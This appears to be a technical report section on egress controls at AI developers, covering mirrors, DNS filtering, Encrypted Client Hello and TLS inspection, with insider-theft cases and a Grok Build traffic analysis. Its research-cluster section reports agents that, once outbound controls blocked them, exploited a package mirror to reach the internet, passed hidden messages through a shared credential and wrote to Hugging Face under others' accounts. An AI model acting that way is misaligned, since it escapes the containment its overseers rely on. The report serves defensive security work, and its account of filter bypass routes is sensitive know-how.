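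A stricter alternative keeps the laptop's list of allowed domains short and provides a remote browser for everything else. The remote browser runs on a separate machine that has no access to company files and sends only a picture of the page to the laptop. Staff can then read any site, and if the company also turns off file transfer and pasting, they cannot upload files to it from the laptop.

#### The research cluster

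Researchers need software packages, public models and datasets, but their experiments rarely need the open web. A mirror is an internal server that keeps copies of this material, so machines in the cluster don't have to contact the public sites. Most of the connections researchers ask for are downloads, and mirrors keep the download sites off the cluster's allowlist.

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes a similar design, in which the company's research environment denied outbound traffic by default and permitted only specific, predefined internet destinations. OpenAI kept the list of permitted destinations short by using private links, which connect to a cloud service without crossing the public internet. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that OpenAI had since hardened this approach and air-gapped some of its systems, cutting them off from outside networks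 entirely.

In the 2026 incident, an agent reached the internet through a package mirror. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could reach Artifactory, a third-party product that OpenAI used as its mirror. On 9 July, OpenAI's outbound controls blocked one agent's attempt to connect to the internet. The agent then exploited weaknesses in Artifactory, which had outside access, and used it to get out. Many workloads also shared one Artifactory credential that could write files, and agents had been using it since May to leave messages for one another.

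An engineer with a login to the cluster could attempt the same thing. The mirror needs a default deny rule that allows connections only to the few package sites it copies from, so that someone who takes control of it still can't reach a rented server. Ordinary users should be able to read from the mirror but not write to it. OpenAI now says it isolates, restricts or replaces such services, and that high-risk workloads have two independent layers of network controls. These workloads can reach web content only through a cache, and other research workloads can use the cache only after case-by-case approval.

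#### Machines holding weights

These machines do not open connections to the internet. If the model serves customers, a gateway in another zone passes their requests in and sends the answers back out. The machines accept connections from that gateway, the job scheduler and internal storage.

The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), which describes protection against the most capable state attackers, goes further and prohibits external connections for the whole research network. The machines that use the weights sit inside that network in isolated enclaves, each in a single building. Enclaves have no direct network links to each other, so staff must carry any large transfer between them on encrypted drives. AI models run their experiments outside the enclaves, in the wider research network.

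Anthropic had not gone that far by May 2025. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it said that it might eventually have to restrict weights to air-gapped networks, and that it had begun to limit how fast data could leave the environments that hold them. To do this, it had to find out how data was leaving its systems, which any company needs to know before it can write an allowlist. Anthropic also said that it was still reducing exceptions and bypasses to its controls. Its standard at the time covered only "basic insiders", who have no access to systems that process weights. It left out employees who have or can request such access, the people best placed to steal the weights.

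The rules between zones matter as much as the rules at the edge. If an engineer can copy weights to the research cluster and from there to a laptop, only the laptop's list of allowed domains limits where the weights can be sent. The developer therefore denies traffic between zones by default too. Staff can log in to the weight machines through a controlled server that shows them a screen but does not transfer files.

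#### Handling an exception

A researcher wants to use a public dataset from data.example in the cluster. The request gives the exact host name, the port, the machines that need access, the reason and an end date. The reviewer asks whether the mirror could fetch the dataset instead, in which case the cluster needs no new rule. If not, the reviewer checks whether the public can upload files to data.example, because an insider could then send stolen code there. A second person approves the rule, and an administrator adds it with a comment that identifies the request.

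In a 2024 post, OpenAI accepted that research sometimes needs exceptions and said they should come with compensating controls. Here the developer could run the download on a separate machine that holds no company code, then move the dataset into the cluster.

Old exceptions tend to pile up because nobody wants to break a colleague's work. Help Net Security's *AWS makes it easier to spot firewall rules that have gone quiet* describes counters that show how often traffic matches each rule, so a team can remove unused rules. Busy rules also deserve attention, because heavy use may mean that people have found a convenient way around the other restrictions.

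### Permitted sites that also hold personal accounts

The main weakness of a domain allowlist is that many of the sites staff need for work also hold their personal accounts, as in Ding's case. Suppose the developer keeps its code at code.example/company and one of its engineers has a personal page at code.example/engineer. The engineer can send company code to the personal page and pass every check described so far, because the two pages have the same domain, IP address and certificate.

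Cloud storage often poses the same problem, and so do AI services, where an employee can paste confidential code into a personal account as easily as into the company's. A category rule can block or allow AI services, but it can't distinguish between accounts.

Sites that seem to be for downloading can also accept uploads. Package registries and model-sharing sites let anyone with an account publish, and many others accept comments or bug reports, which can hold a page of code. In May 2026, OpenAI's agents used the company's controlled web cache to write to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, under other people's accounts.

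Distinguishing a personal account from a company one usually requires decrypting traffic or using controls on the provider's side, such as a setting that blocks logins to outside accounts from the company's network.

Without either, the developer can still choose services that give it its own address. It can run its own code host inside the network, use a provider that assigns it a separate host name, or set up a private link that leads only to its own storage account. It can then remove the shared domain from the list, as long as a mirror supplies the open-source code researchers used to download there. This works well in the cluster, where needs are few and predictable, but is much harder on laptops, because staff use too many shared services for the developer to replace them all.

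### Cost and gain in each zone

Strict rules are easiest to justify on the machines that hold weights, because few people work on them directly and none of them needs to browse the web there. The burden falls mainly on the engineers who run the machines, who have to bring in every package and fix through a review. For most companies, removing the direct network route to their most valuable files is worth that extra work. The full enclave design imposes a much greater burden. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that it may make training across several sites infeasible, because machines at different sites normally exchange large amounts of data throughout a run. A company that trains this way would have to permit links between its own sites and protect them by other means.

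The gain is still large in the research cluster, which holds valuable code and offers a path towards the weights, but the rules interrupt more people there. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that meeting the company's new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and that a significant number of workloads were still on hold in August until staff could move them to the new environment. Network rules were only part of that work, because OpenAI was also strengthening the isolation of untrusted code and rebuilding systems already in use. A company that starts with default deny and good mirrors should face less disruption, although its researchers will still have to wait for a reviewer when an experiment needs something new.

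How quickly the company answers those requests may decide whether the rules last. Most researchers will ask for approval if it takes an hour, but if it takes two weeks, they will look for another route and their managers will press for broad, permanent exceptions.

A strict allowlist is most disruptive and least useful on laptops. It interferes with every employee's work every day, and an insider can still upload a source repository to the shared services that remain on the list. Blocking file-sharing sites and personal email is less disruptive and still stops a departing employee who hurriedly tries the obvious places. The developer can protect source code better by keeping it off laptops altogether, so that engineers edit it on machines in the research cluster and the laptop only displays it. Engineers could still photograph the screen or copy out text by hand, but to upload a whole repository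 they would have to get it past the cluster's much shorter allowlist.

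## Filtering DNS lookups when lookups and server names are encrypted

DNS filtering lets a company block a destination when a device looks up the destination's address, before any connection starts. It covers every device that uses the company's resolver, including phones and printers that can't run security software. Traditionally, if a lookup bypassed the filter, a firewall could still read the server name in the TLS handshake and block the connection. Encrypted DNS can now hide the lookup from the company, and Encrypted Client Hello (ECH) can hide the server name.

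### How a DNS filter works

Rose, Liu and Gibson (2026), in *Secure Domain Name System (DNS) Deployment Guide*, recommend DNS filtering wherever it is technically feasible. Their guide, which replaced NIST's 2013 edition, treats DNS as a security control as well as a service. At an AI developer, the procedure might look like this:

1. Administrators run a resolver or rent one from a security provider, and use device management software to point every company machine at it.
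2. A firewall blocks lookups to all other resolvers. Traditional DNS uses port 53, so the company can block that port and make an exception for its own resolver.
3. When a query arrives, the resolver compares the name with a blocklist. Security firms supply feeds that keep the list of malicious domains current, and the company adds its own entries or whole categories, such as file-sharing sites.
4. If the name matches, the resolver usually replies that the domain does not exist. Otherwise it finds the address and returns it.
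5. The resolver logs the query, the answer and the address of the machine that sent the query.

A blocklist stops only domains that someone has already reviewed. An engineer could register a new domain for a few dollars, point it at a rented server and upload source code there before any provider had categorized it. Some filters therefore block any domain registered within a set period, such as the last 30 days. An insider can still get around this rule by registering a domain and waiting. The rule also blocks some legitimate new sites, so staff need a quick way to get them unblocked.

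APNIC (2025), the Asia-Pacific internet address registry, describes a stricter DNS service that resolves only vetted sites. Such an allowlist suits a research cluster much better than it suits laptops.

Rose and colleagues advise companies to log every blocked query and to keep a complete log for investigations, even if they send a shorter version to their alert system. Machines change addresses, so investigators also need a history of which machine held which address. A filter at the edge of the network is cheaper to run, but it may record only the internal server that forwarded a query, not the laptop that sent it.

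Companies also need to plan for cloud filter outages. Some let machines fall back to ordinary lookups during an outage. Unless the company's own servers run a second filter, those machines can resolve every forbidden name until the service returns.

### What a lookup leaves out

A DNS lookup contains only a domain name, so a DNS filter can't tell the engineer's personal page at code.example from the company's page, or a large upload from a quick visit.

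An insider can also skip the lookup. If the engineer knows the IP address of a rented server, a short script can connect to it directly, leaving the resolver nothing to block or log, so a firewall has to stop the connection. *Encrypted Client Hello Deployment Considerations* (Campling, Vixie and colleagues, 2026) describes one method, zero-trust DNS, in which the firewall blocks all outbound traffic except to addresses that the company's resolver has returned. A connection therefore requires a lookup, but the firewall still can't distinguish between two sites that share an address.

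The explicit proxy in the research cluster looks up outside names, so the developer can set the resolver to answer only for internal names. This makes it harder to smuggle data out inside DNS queries.

### Encrypted DNS

Encrypted DNS hides lookups from anyone listening between a machine and its resolver. This helps companies too, because a laptop on hotel Wi-Fi otherwise reveals the name of every site it looks up. However, a machine can also use encrypted DNS with resolvers the company does not control. Rose and colleagues list the ports each protocol uses and explain how to block unauthorised resolvers.

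| Protocol | Port | How to block outside resolvers |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional DNS | UDP and TCP 53 | Block the port |
| DNS over TLS (DoT) | TCP 853 | Block the port |
| DNS over QUIC (DoQ) | UDP 853 | Block the port |
| DNS over HTTPS (DoH) | TCP and UDP 443 | Refuse the names and addresses of known public resolvers; lock device settings |

DoH is the hardest to block because it shares port 443 with ordinary web traffic. Most programs leave lookups to the operating system, which uses the resolver the company has chosen, but some browsers and apps have their own resolver and can bypass it. If the engineer's browser sends its lookups to a public DoH service, the company's resolver never receives the query for files.example, and the firewall records only another encrypted connection.

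The US National Security Agency (NSA) recommends that companies use only a designated DNS resolver, according to Security Magazine. An outside provider may run it, but it should support encrypted lookups, and the company should disable and block all other encrypted resolvers. If the designated resolver doesn't support DNS over HTTPS (DoH), machines should still use that resolver, and the company should turn off encrypted DNS.

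CISA's *Encrypted DNS Implementation Guidance* (2024) helps federal agencies meet a requirement to encrypt DNS traffic where technically feasible. CyberMaterial's *CISA Issues DNS Security Guidelines* summarises the guidance's suggested phases. An agency first sends its lookups through CISA's filtering resolver, then blocks unauthorised DNS, then encrypts its own lookups, and finally extends encryption to travelling and cloud machines.

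The key step for a company is to lock the DNS settings on its laptops and in their browsers so that users can't select another resolver. A travelling laptop can reach the company's resolver through the VPN or use an approved cloud resolver directly. Encryption does not weaken the filter in either case, because the resolver decrypts each query before checking and logging it. Separate monitoring devices that passively read DNS traffic can no longer read the queries, so the company has to collect its query logs from the resolver.

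No list of public DoH servers is complete, and an engineer could run a private one on a rented machine. But that server would only provide an address, which the engineer could just as easily write down, and a default-deny firewall or proxy would still block connections to that address. DNS filtering works well against careless users and ordinary software, but a determined insider can get around it unless a firewall or proxy also restricts destinations.

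### How Encrypted Client Hello works

The browser sends the server name before it and the server share any keys, so ECH needs a key that the browser can obtain in advance. Rescorla and colleagues define the encryption in RFC 9849. *Bootstrapping TLS Encrypted ClientHello with DNS Service Bindings* (Schwartz, Bishop and Nygren, 2026), the companion standard published as RFC 9848, defines how sites publish the key.

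Suppose files.example uses a large hosting provider that runs ECH under the name provider.example.

1. The provider creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one. It publishes the other in DNS, in a record type called HTTPS, together with provider.example as the public name.
2. The browser looks up files.example and receives its address and this record.
3. The browser writes its real ClientHello, called the inner hello, which names files.example. It pads the message so that its length gives away less about the name, and encrypts it with the published key.
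4. It writes a second ClientHello, the outer hello, which names provider.example. It puts the encrypted inner hello in an extension field of the outer one and sends the result.
5. The provider's server decrypts the inner hello, and the handshake continues for files.example. Eight bytes of the server's reply confirm to the browser that this worked.
6. If the server can't decrypt the inner hello, perhaps because the key is out of date, it completes the handshake as provider.example and sends a current key. The browser checks the certificate for provider.example, closes the connection without sending any data, and tries again.

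*Encrypted Client Hello* (Ullrich, 2026) includes a real example of such a record. A string of letters and digits in the record encodes both the key and the public name cloudflare-ech.com. This name belongs to Cloudflare, which delivers web traffic for millions of sites.

During the engineer's upload, a filter on the network can see provider.example, the provider's IP address, and the size and timing of the packets. It can't tell files.example from the other sites that share the key. Schwartz and colleagues point out that someone who can list all K of those sites can guess the right one with probability at least 1/K, and can do much better by weighing the sites' popularity or analysing the traffic. *The Fragile Privacy of Encrypted Client Hello*, by Hajda, Oezdil and colleagues, reports that more than a million domains often shared a single Cloudflare key.

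A firewall with a blocklist that contains files.example lets the upload through because provider.example isn't on the list. A firewall with an allowlist blocks provider.example, but it also blocks every approved site that uses the same public name. When staff complain, an administrator may add the public name to the allowlist. For Cloudflare, that one entry could permit more than a million domains.

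Public names can also be misleading. Hajda and colleagues found google.com as the public name in 11 configurations on rented servers in Tokyo and Helsinki, and suggest that the operators may have wanted to disguise their sites. A filter should therefore rely on a public name no more than on any other server name, and should compare it with the destination address.

### Keeping the real name visible

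The simplest answer is to filter at the resolver. ECH does not hide the site's name from the resolver, because the browser has to look up the site before connecting to it. Cloudflare, the largest operator of ECH, also advises companies to apply domain-name rules at the resolver in its documentation, *ECH Protocol*.

A company that also wants its firewall to read server names has to stop its machines from using ECH. Rescorla and colleagues mention group policy, the central settings a company applies to its computers, as one way to turn it off. This works only for programs that offer a group policy setting for ECH.

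#### Removing the key from DNS

The company's resolver can remove the ECH key from each DNS answer before returning it. Without a key, the browser sends an ordinary ClientHello with files.example in the server name field, where the firewall can read it. This also works for command-line tools and apps that have no ECH setting, provided they get their keys from the company's resolver.

The resolver can instead withhold the whole HTTPS record. Ullrich notes that this also prevents the use of QUIC, which may suit a company that already blocks it. The resolver should return a valid answer without a key rather than ignore the query. Schwartz and colleagues say clients should abandon a connection if they detect someone blocking these lookups.

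A program that checks digital signatures on DNS records could also notice a missing key, but few sites sign their records. Hajda and colleagues found signatures on only 15 of the 1.1 million ECH records in their survey. A few sites may stop working, because the standard lets an operator make a domain reachable only through ECH.

Rescorla and colleagues accept that ECH can't hide a site's name from someone who controls DNS. That person could return a different address for each name and identify the site from the address the browser then contacts.

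An insider's own program doesn't have to get its key from DNS. The standard allows keys to be preinstalled in programs, so an engineer could write one that includes the key for a rented server. A destination rule would have to stop that connection.

#### Blocking ECH at the firewall

Firewalls can also look for ECH directly. The manual for one Fortinet product describes settings that block sessions containing the ECH extension, block particular public names, and strip keys from DNS answers.

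Blocking connections that carry the ECH extension needs care because browsers send a dummy extension, filled with random data, to sites that don't support ECH. Firefox made about 180 million genuine ECH handshakes a day in 2025 and more than 60 billion with the dummy, according to Hajda and colleagues. A rule that blocked both would break more than 300 ordinary connections for every real use of ECH. Blocking by public name is more precise, and it is currently easy because the name is fixed and well known, according to Ristić (2026) in *ECH Is Done, But Can We Make It Work?*

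#### Running an inspecting proxy

If a proxy that decrypts traffic doesn't support ECH, the TLS standard requires it to ignore the extension, and the following happens:

1. The proxy reads provider.example in the outer hello and presents its own certificate for that name.
2. On a managed laptop, the browser trusts the company root certificate and accepts this certificate. The reply contains no sign of ECH, so the browser concludes that the server has turned ECH off.
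3. The browser closes the connection without sending any data and opens another without ECH.
4. The new ClientHello names files.example, and the proxy can inspect the connection as usual.

This method requires an extra connection. On a device without the company root, the browser rejects the certificate at the second step and the connection fails. The browser must not then retry with an unencrypted server name, because a stranger on the network could otherwise force it to reveal the site.

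This also requires the proxy to decrypt connections to the public name. If an administrator has exempted provider.example from inspection, the proxy passes the outer hello through, ECH succeeds, and the company sees none of the sites behind that name.

### How widely sites and browsers use ECH

Hajda and colleagues published broad measurements in 2026, based on data from August 2024 to September 2025.

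| What they measured | When | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 13.4 million domains | February 2025 | 1.1 million (8.2%) published an ECH key |
| Responsive sites among the million most popular | July 2025 | 15.6% published a key |
| Firefox users | April to September 2025 | About 21% used ECH at least once on a typical day |

Cloudflare ran 99.99% of the domains with ECH keys. It had turned ECH on by default for free-plan customers in August and September 2024.

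The researchers also loaded about 150,000 of these sites in Firefox, using an encrypted resolver, and checked every request. In 97% of cases the first connection hid the site's name, but 8.9% of the sites exposed their domain while the page loaded, often through a subdomain such as www or cdn. Almost every page exposed at least one server name, which the researchers attributed to the pages relying heavily on content from third-party sites that don't support ECH. A company may therefore find traces of a hidden visit in its logs, but it can't base a filtering rule on them.

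Ristić reported in April 2026 that the major browsers supported ECH and that OpenSSL, the encryption library on most web servers, had just added it in version 4.0. He expected the new version to take some years to reach most operating systems, and said Cloudflare's was the only large deployment so far.

More programs may soon use ECH automatically. *Don’t be scared of HTTP RR and ECH* (Fortuna, 2026), a presentation from Google's Jigsaw unit, describes a goal to enable it by default in networking libraries and apps. Fortuna sent the dummy extension to 10,000 popular domains and found no lasting failures. In a test across 878 mobile networks, only three showed a failure specific to ECH, though another 201 failed with or without it. If libraries adopt this default, a company can no longer manage ECH through browser settings alone.

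### The dispute over ECH

ECH is meant to stop internet providers, Wi-Fi operators and governments from reading the server name and learning which site a person is visiting. The person may have no reason to trust any of them. Rescorla and colleagues want every site behind one provider to look the same to such observers. They make no exception for security products in their threat model, which gives a device that filters on unencrypted packet contents as an example of a passive attacker.

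Censorship strengthens this case. Hajda and colleagues cite research showing that Russia blocks ClientHello messages that contain Cloudflare's public name. Ristić writes that Spain blocks large parts of Cloudflare's network during football matches.

Campling and colleagues object to how ECH may reach private networks, not to the standard itself. A person usually chooses to use a VPN, but a software maker can turn on ECH without the user or the device's owner knowing. When TLS 1.3 hid the server's certificate, many filters began to rely on the server name, which ECH now hides as well.

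Their document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that the IETF has not adopted as a standard. Two of its five authors and five of its other contributors work at Broadcom, which sells network security products and so has a commercial interest in filters that can read server names. The technical problem is still real, and Rescorla and colleagues acknowledge that ECH may break uses that depend on the information it hides.

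The draft's objections are strongest for schools and small businesses, which often filter devices they don't own and can't afford to manage. They are weaker for an AI developer, which can keep personal devices off any network that holds code or weights.

The draft also warns that a company may decrypt more traffic than before if it can't see server names, and this warning does apply to an AI developer. Many inspection systems use the server name to decide which connections to leave encrypted, such as visits to a bank, so ECH could reduce employees' privacy. An explicit proxy largely avoids this problem because the browser sends the site's name in its CONNECT request, which ECH does not encrypt.

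### Which filters still work

Encrypted Client Hello (ECH) most disrupts filters that passively read server names from network traffic. Whether a company can restore these filters depends on how much control it has over the device.

| Filter | Unmanaged device | Managed machine |
|---|---|---|
| Company resolver | Receives the real name only if the device uses it | Receives the real name |
| Monitor or firewall that reads server names | Reads only the public name | Reads the real name once the company disables ECH or removes keys from DNS |
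| Explicit proxy | Receives the real name if the device uses the proxy | Receives the real name |
| TLS inspection | Connection fails without the company root | Reads the real name after the browser retries |
| Address rules and volume caps | No change | No change |

In the research cluster, ECH changes little if machines must use an explicit proxy with a short allowlist. The machines that hold weights have no route to the internet in any case. Laptops need the most attention because they run many more programs and connect to far more sites.

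A laptop counts as managed only if its user can't undo the settings. An engineer with administrator rights could install another browser, choose a public resolver and turn ECH back on. A tester can check whether the settings hold by using an ordinary staff account to try changing the DNS settings, send a lookup to an outside resolver, and open Cloudflare's test page, which shows whether the browser is using ECH. The tester should repeat all three checks on hotel or home Wi-Fi, where the office firewall can't block traffic that a missing setting on the laptop lets through.

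## Decrypting traffic: how TLS inspection works and what it reveals

DNS filters and domain allowlists allow or block a connection based on the site's name, so they treat an ordinary upload and a theft the same way if both go to a permitted site. To tell the two apart, a company has to read the request. The usual method is TLS inspection at a proxy, which NIST calls "break and inspect".

### One connection becomes two

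Suppose the company permits files.example because some teams share documents there, and the engineer again uploads the 50-megabyte source code archive to a personal account.

1. Months earlier, administrators created a company root certificate and installed it on every managed laptop. The inspection proxy has the use of the matching private key, ideally through a separate hardware module that signs certificates without ever releasing the key.
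2. The engineer's browser opens a connection, and the proxy answers in the site's place. It reads the site's name and applies the company's rules. In an IETF draft, Andreasen lists outcomes such as passing the connection through, decrypting it or denying it.
3. To decrypt, the proxy opens its own TLS connection to files.example and receives the site's real certificate.
4. The proxy makes the usual certificate checks in the browser's place, because the browser never receives the real certificate.
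5. The proxy issues a substitute on the spot. It copies the domain name from the real certificate, inserts a public key of its own, and signs the result with the company root's private key.
6. The browser verifies the substitute, finds the company root in its trust store and finishes the handshake. There are now two encrypted connections with different keys, and between them the data is readable inside the proxy.
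7. The browser sends the request and the archive. The proxy decrypts them and gives them to the inspection software. It then either blocks the upload or encrypts it with the second connection's keys and sends it on.

How the proxy handles the last step affects whether inspection can prevent a theft or only detect it. If the proxy holds the whole archive until the software has finished scanning, it can block every byte, but the user has to wait and the proxy needs space for everyone's files at once. If it forwards the data as it arrives, most of the archive may have left before the software finds anything. Very large files make these problems worse, and a company may set a size above which the proxy doesn't scan. An AI developer's proxy should block files above that size, since a weights file would be among them.

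Inspection also takes computing power. Wilkens, Haas and colleagues (2021) explain in *Passive, Transparent, and Selective TLS Decryption for Network Security Monitoring* that an intercepting proxy performs two key exchanges per connection, compared with one for a browser. The proxy also decrypts and re-encrypts every byte in both directions, including all 50 megabytes of the engineer's upload.

### What the decrypted request contains

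Without decryption, the company knew only that a laptop had sent about 50 megabytes to files.example. The proxy can now record much more, as the example below shows. The values are invented, but a real upload has the same parts.

| Detail | Example | What it tells an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Account | A login token for engineer77 | Who receives the file |
| Web address | files.example/engineer77/private | Which folder or page it goes to |
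| Method | POST | The browser is sending data, not just reading a page |
| File name | holiday-photos.zip | What the sender called it |
| Content | Several thousand source files | What it really is |
| Size | 50,213,884 bytes | Whether it matches a known file |

The account is often the most useful of these, because it distinguishes the company's storage from an employee's personal storage. A token is usually a meaningless string, so the inspection software has to connect it to a person, either by noting the user name when the engineer logs in or by finding the account name in the site's replies. With some cloud services, the proxy can also add a header to login requests that identifies the company's organisation, and the service then refuses logins to any other. This would block uploads to personal accounts like the one Ding used at Google, provided the service supports it.

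The method and file name are easier to manipulate. Browsers normally upload with POST or PUT and fetch pages with GET, but a program can put a few kilobytes of code into the address of a GET request, which a rule that examines only POST requests would miss. The sender chooses the file name, and xAI alleges that Li renamed files before uploading them.

Modern browsers send many requests through one connection, so an outside observer can measure only the connection's total traffic. The proxy can separate the requests, measure each file's exact size and compute its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. If investigators later find a file with the same hash in the company's backups, they can prove which file left.

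The proxy can log all of this without keeping the file. If each upload record is 500 bytes and staff make a million uploads a day, two years of records take up about 365 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary drive. Keeping the decrypted files as well would cost far more and create a second copy of the data the company wants to protect.

### How forward secrecy ended the older method

Many companies inspected traffic to their own servers without altering the connection. A device called a tap copied the packets as they passed, and a monitor decrypted the copies.

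This passive decryption relied on the RSA key exchange in TLS 1.2. The client chose a random secret, encrypted it with the public key in the server's certificate and sent it to the server. Both sides then derived their session keys from that secret. A monitor with a copy of the server's private key could recover the secret from the copied packets and decrypt the session, even a year later. Anyone who stole the key could do the same. *Addressing Visibility Challenges with TLS 1.3* (Polk, Souppaya and Barker, 2021) adds that the key's holder could also impersonate the server.

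TLS 1.3 replaced this with a Diffie-Hellman exchange. In the simplest form of the exchange, everyone knows a large prime number p and a smaller number g.

- The client picks a private number a and sends A = g^a mod p.
- The server picks a private number b and sends B = g^b mod p.
- The client computes B^a mod p and the server computes A^b mod p. Both results equal g^(ab) mod p, which becomes the shared secret.

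A monitor that copies A and B can't compute the secret without a or b. The client and server normally choose new private numbers for each connection and delete them afterwards. The private key behind the server's certificate only signs the exchange, so a copy of that key no longer decrypts anything. This property is called forward secrecy, and it protects past sessions even if someone later steals the server's key. TLS 1.2 made it optional, and companies that used passive decryption had to leave it off.

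Some banks wanted the old arrangement back. The European standards body ETSI published a variant of TLS 1.3, Enterprise Transport Security, in which a server keeps the same b and shares it with monitors. De Carné de Carnavalet and van Oorschot report that the variant was listed in the public catalogue of security vulnerabilities for lacking forward secrecy, and that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, urged people not to use it. The two researchers consider the criticism partly misplaced, because the variant applies only inside a company's network and traffic on the public internet keeps ordinary TLS. Even with this variant, a company still needs a firewall that breaks the connection in two when an employee connects to an outside site.

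### What NIST tested

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence worked with banks and equipment makers to find replacements for passive decryption. Newhouse, Souppaya and colleagues (2025) published the final guide in September 2025. NIST's *Build Implementation* describes the project's four working systems, which use three methods.

Before each fixed period, such as a day, a key management system generates a Diffie-Hellman private number b and sends it to both the server and a decryptor. The server uses b for every connection in that period. A tap copies the packets, and the decryptor combines b with each client's public value A to work out the session keys. A thief who obtains b can read the traffic recorded during that period. Once the company has deleted every copy of b, that period's traffic has forward secrecy again.

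**Exported session keys.** An agent on the server captures each connection's keys as the server negotiates them and sends them to the decryptor, along with a random number from the ClientHello to identify the connection. The method works with any version of TLS and leaves the key exchange unchanged, but the company has to store new keys for every connection. Souppaya and colleagues warn that someone with session keys can alter live traffic as well as read it, and that recorded traffic stays at risk until the company destroys either the recording or the keys.

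NIST built two break-and-inspect devices using products from different vendors. Each device holds the servers' own certificates and private keys, so clients don't need a company root certificate. When NIST wrote the description, it had demonstrated live decryption with the devices, but not the later decryption of stored traffic.

None of these results covers the engineer's upload. Polk and colleagues excluded outbound connections from the project at the start, and the finished techniques apply only to traffic within a company's own environment. The company can't install an agent or a chosen key on files.example's servers.

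The techniques may still help an AI developer inside its network. An engineer who wants to steal weights might first copy them from the storage servers to the research cluster, and the developer controls both ends of that connection. Staying on TLS 1.2 to keep the old method is a poor alternative. NIST's *Now Available*, which announced the final guide, notes that moving to TLS 1.3 also lets companies adopt encryption designed to resist quantum computers.

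### Taking keys from the company's laptops

Both ends of a connection compute the same Diffie-Hellman secret, so a company can also get the session keys from the client. Wilkens and colleagues tested this with Firefox, which can write its TLS secrets to a file. A small program read the file and sent the secrets to a modified Zeek, a network monitor, which used them to decrypt a copy of the traffic.

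The test traffic came from the 1,000 most popular websites in Alexa's ranking. Zeek took about 2.5 times as long to decrypt and analyse this traffic as to analyse the same traffic in readable form. Decryption keys sometimes arrived after the data they belonged to, but delaying the copied traffic by 40 milliseconds let Zeek decrypt 99.99% of connections in the tests without delaying the user's own connection.

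This method keeps the browser's connection to the real site intact, so the browser can still check the site's certificate. A laptop can also withhold the keys for certain sites, such as a bank, so the monitor can't read those visits. With a proxy, employees have to trust that the company has set up such exceptions correctly.

The same freedom lets an insider avoid decryption. An engineer can use a program that doesn't export its keys, or stop the one that forwards them. The company could treat any connection without a key as suspicious, but de Carné de Carnavalet and van Oorschot found that only a few applications supported key export. The prototype also supported only one set of TLS 1.2 ciphers and couldn't decrypt resumed sessions, which are common on the web. The monitor can't stop an upload because it works on a copy of the traffic.

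### Inspection on the device itself

Security software on the laptop can read the archive before the browser encrypts it, so it needs neither keys nor a substitute certificate. It can also record information that never crosses the network, including where the file came from, which program opened it and whether someone copied it to a USB drive. When Ding pasted documents into Apple Notes, such software might have recorded the copying, while a network proxy could have captured only the resulting PDFs.

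But the software runs on a machine in the insider's possession. Souppaya and colleagues write that sophisticated attackers often begin by disabling or evading such tools, and that some older systems can't run them at all. They advise sending log entries to a central system immediately, because an attacker can delete entries held on the machine for the next batch. Several of the guide's authors work for companies that sell network inspection products, but this advice fits the xAI case, where Li allegedly deleted logs from his laptop.

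Network records also help check whether a device's security software is working. If the proxy logs a large upload from a laptop whose security software reported nothing, either the software has failed or someone has switched it off.

| Method | Can it read an upload to an outside site? | Can it stop the upload? | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-and-inspect proxy | Yes | Yes | Processes every byte twice; concentrates risk in one system |
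| Copy of a server's RSA key | No | No | Needs TLS 1.2 without forward secrecy |
| Limited-life Diffie-Hellman key | No | No | One stolen key exposes a whole period |
| Session keys from the server | No | No | New keys to store for every connection |
| Session keys from the laptop | Yes, if the program exports them | No | Few programs do; the user may interfere |
| Software on the device | Yes | Yes | Must run on every machine; the user may interfere |

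For uploads to outside sites, the practical choice is usually a proxy, software on the device, or both. A proxy covers every managed machine that sends traffic through it and is harder for an engineer to tamper with. But flaws in the proxy can weaken security for everyone behind it, and some programs reject its certificates. Device software partly covers those programs, and it also covers removable drives.

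### The Grok Build case

In July 2026 a researcher used the same technique on a single laptop and found that xAI's coding assistant, Grok Build, was uploading whole source repositories. Grok Build is a command-line tool that reads a developer's code and sends parts of it to a Grok model, which answers questions or proposes changes. *What xAI's Grok Build CLI Actually Sends to xAI* (cereblab, 2026) describes tests of version 0.2.93 on a Mac.

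cereblab installed mitmproxy, an open-source intercepting proxy, and added its root certificate to the laptop's trusted list. Two settings then directed Grok Build's traffic to the proxy and told the tool to accept the proxy's certificates. The tool did not insist on xAI's own certificate, so it accepted the substitutes. For each request, the proxy recorded the method, host, path, size and the server's response. It also saved the contents of requests to xAI. cereblab had put unique markers in the test files, along with fake passwords, so that any file in the traffic would be easy to identify.

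#### Two streams to one host

The largest recorded test used a 12 GB repository of random files, which the model had no need to read. The decrypted traffic fell into two streams:

- Five requests to the path /v1/responses carried the conversation with the model. They totalled 196,705 bytes, or 192 KB.
- Requests to the path /v1/storage carried 5.10 GiB, about 27,800 times as much. Nearly all of it was in 73 chunks of about 75 MB, and the server accepted every one.

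cereblab stopped the recording while chunks were still going out, so the test doesn't show whether all 12 GB would have left.

In a smaller test, cereblab told the tool to reply "OK" without opening any files, then captured a 152 KB upload from a real project. The upload was a Git bundle, a single file that holds a repository and its history. Running Git's copy command on the bundle restored the project's four saved versions and 47 files, including a marked file the tool had not been told to read. The test gave the same result on a second project.

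#### The byte count that missed it

Before this, cereblab had concluded the opposite. A tool that counts each program's network traffic had shown less than 1 MB leaving the Grok process, so cereblab inferred that the large uploads had failed and that Grok Build had deleted them locally.

The count missed the uploads because they were handled by a separate process from the one cereblab was watching. A count limited to xAI's host would also have missed some large uploads, which went straight to Google's storage servers. cereblab withdrew the conclusion after decrypting the traffic.

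Measuring the total data leaving the laptop would have caught the 12 GB test, but probably not the smaller one, whose 152 KB bundle held an entire project. That bundle was smaller than the five model requests in the large test combined, so a developer's normal work with the assistant could easily hide it.

#### What each control would have shown

Suppose an AI developer had approved Grok Build for its engineers and they ran these tests on the company network.

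| Control | 12 GB repository | Small project |
|---|---|---|
| Domain filter | A permitted xAI host | The same permitted host |
| Byte count for the main process | Probably under 1 MB, as in the earlier check | Nothing unusual |
| Byte count for the whole laptop | More than 5 GiB going out | About 152 KB, easily lost in normal use |
| Decryption | 73 large storage uploads beside five small model requests | A complete copy of the project and its history |

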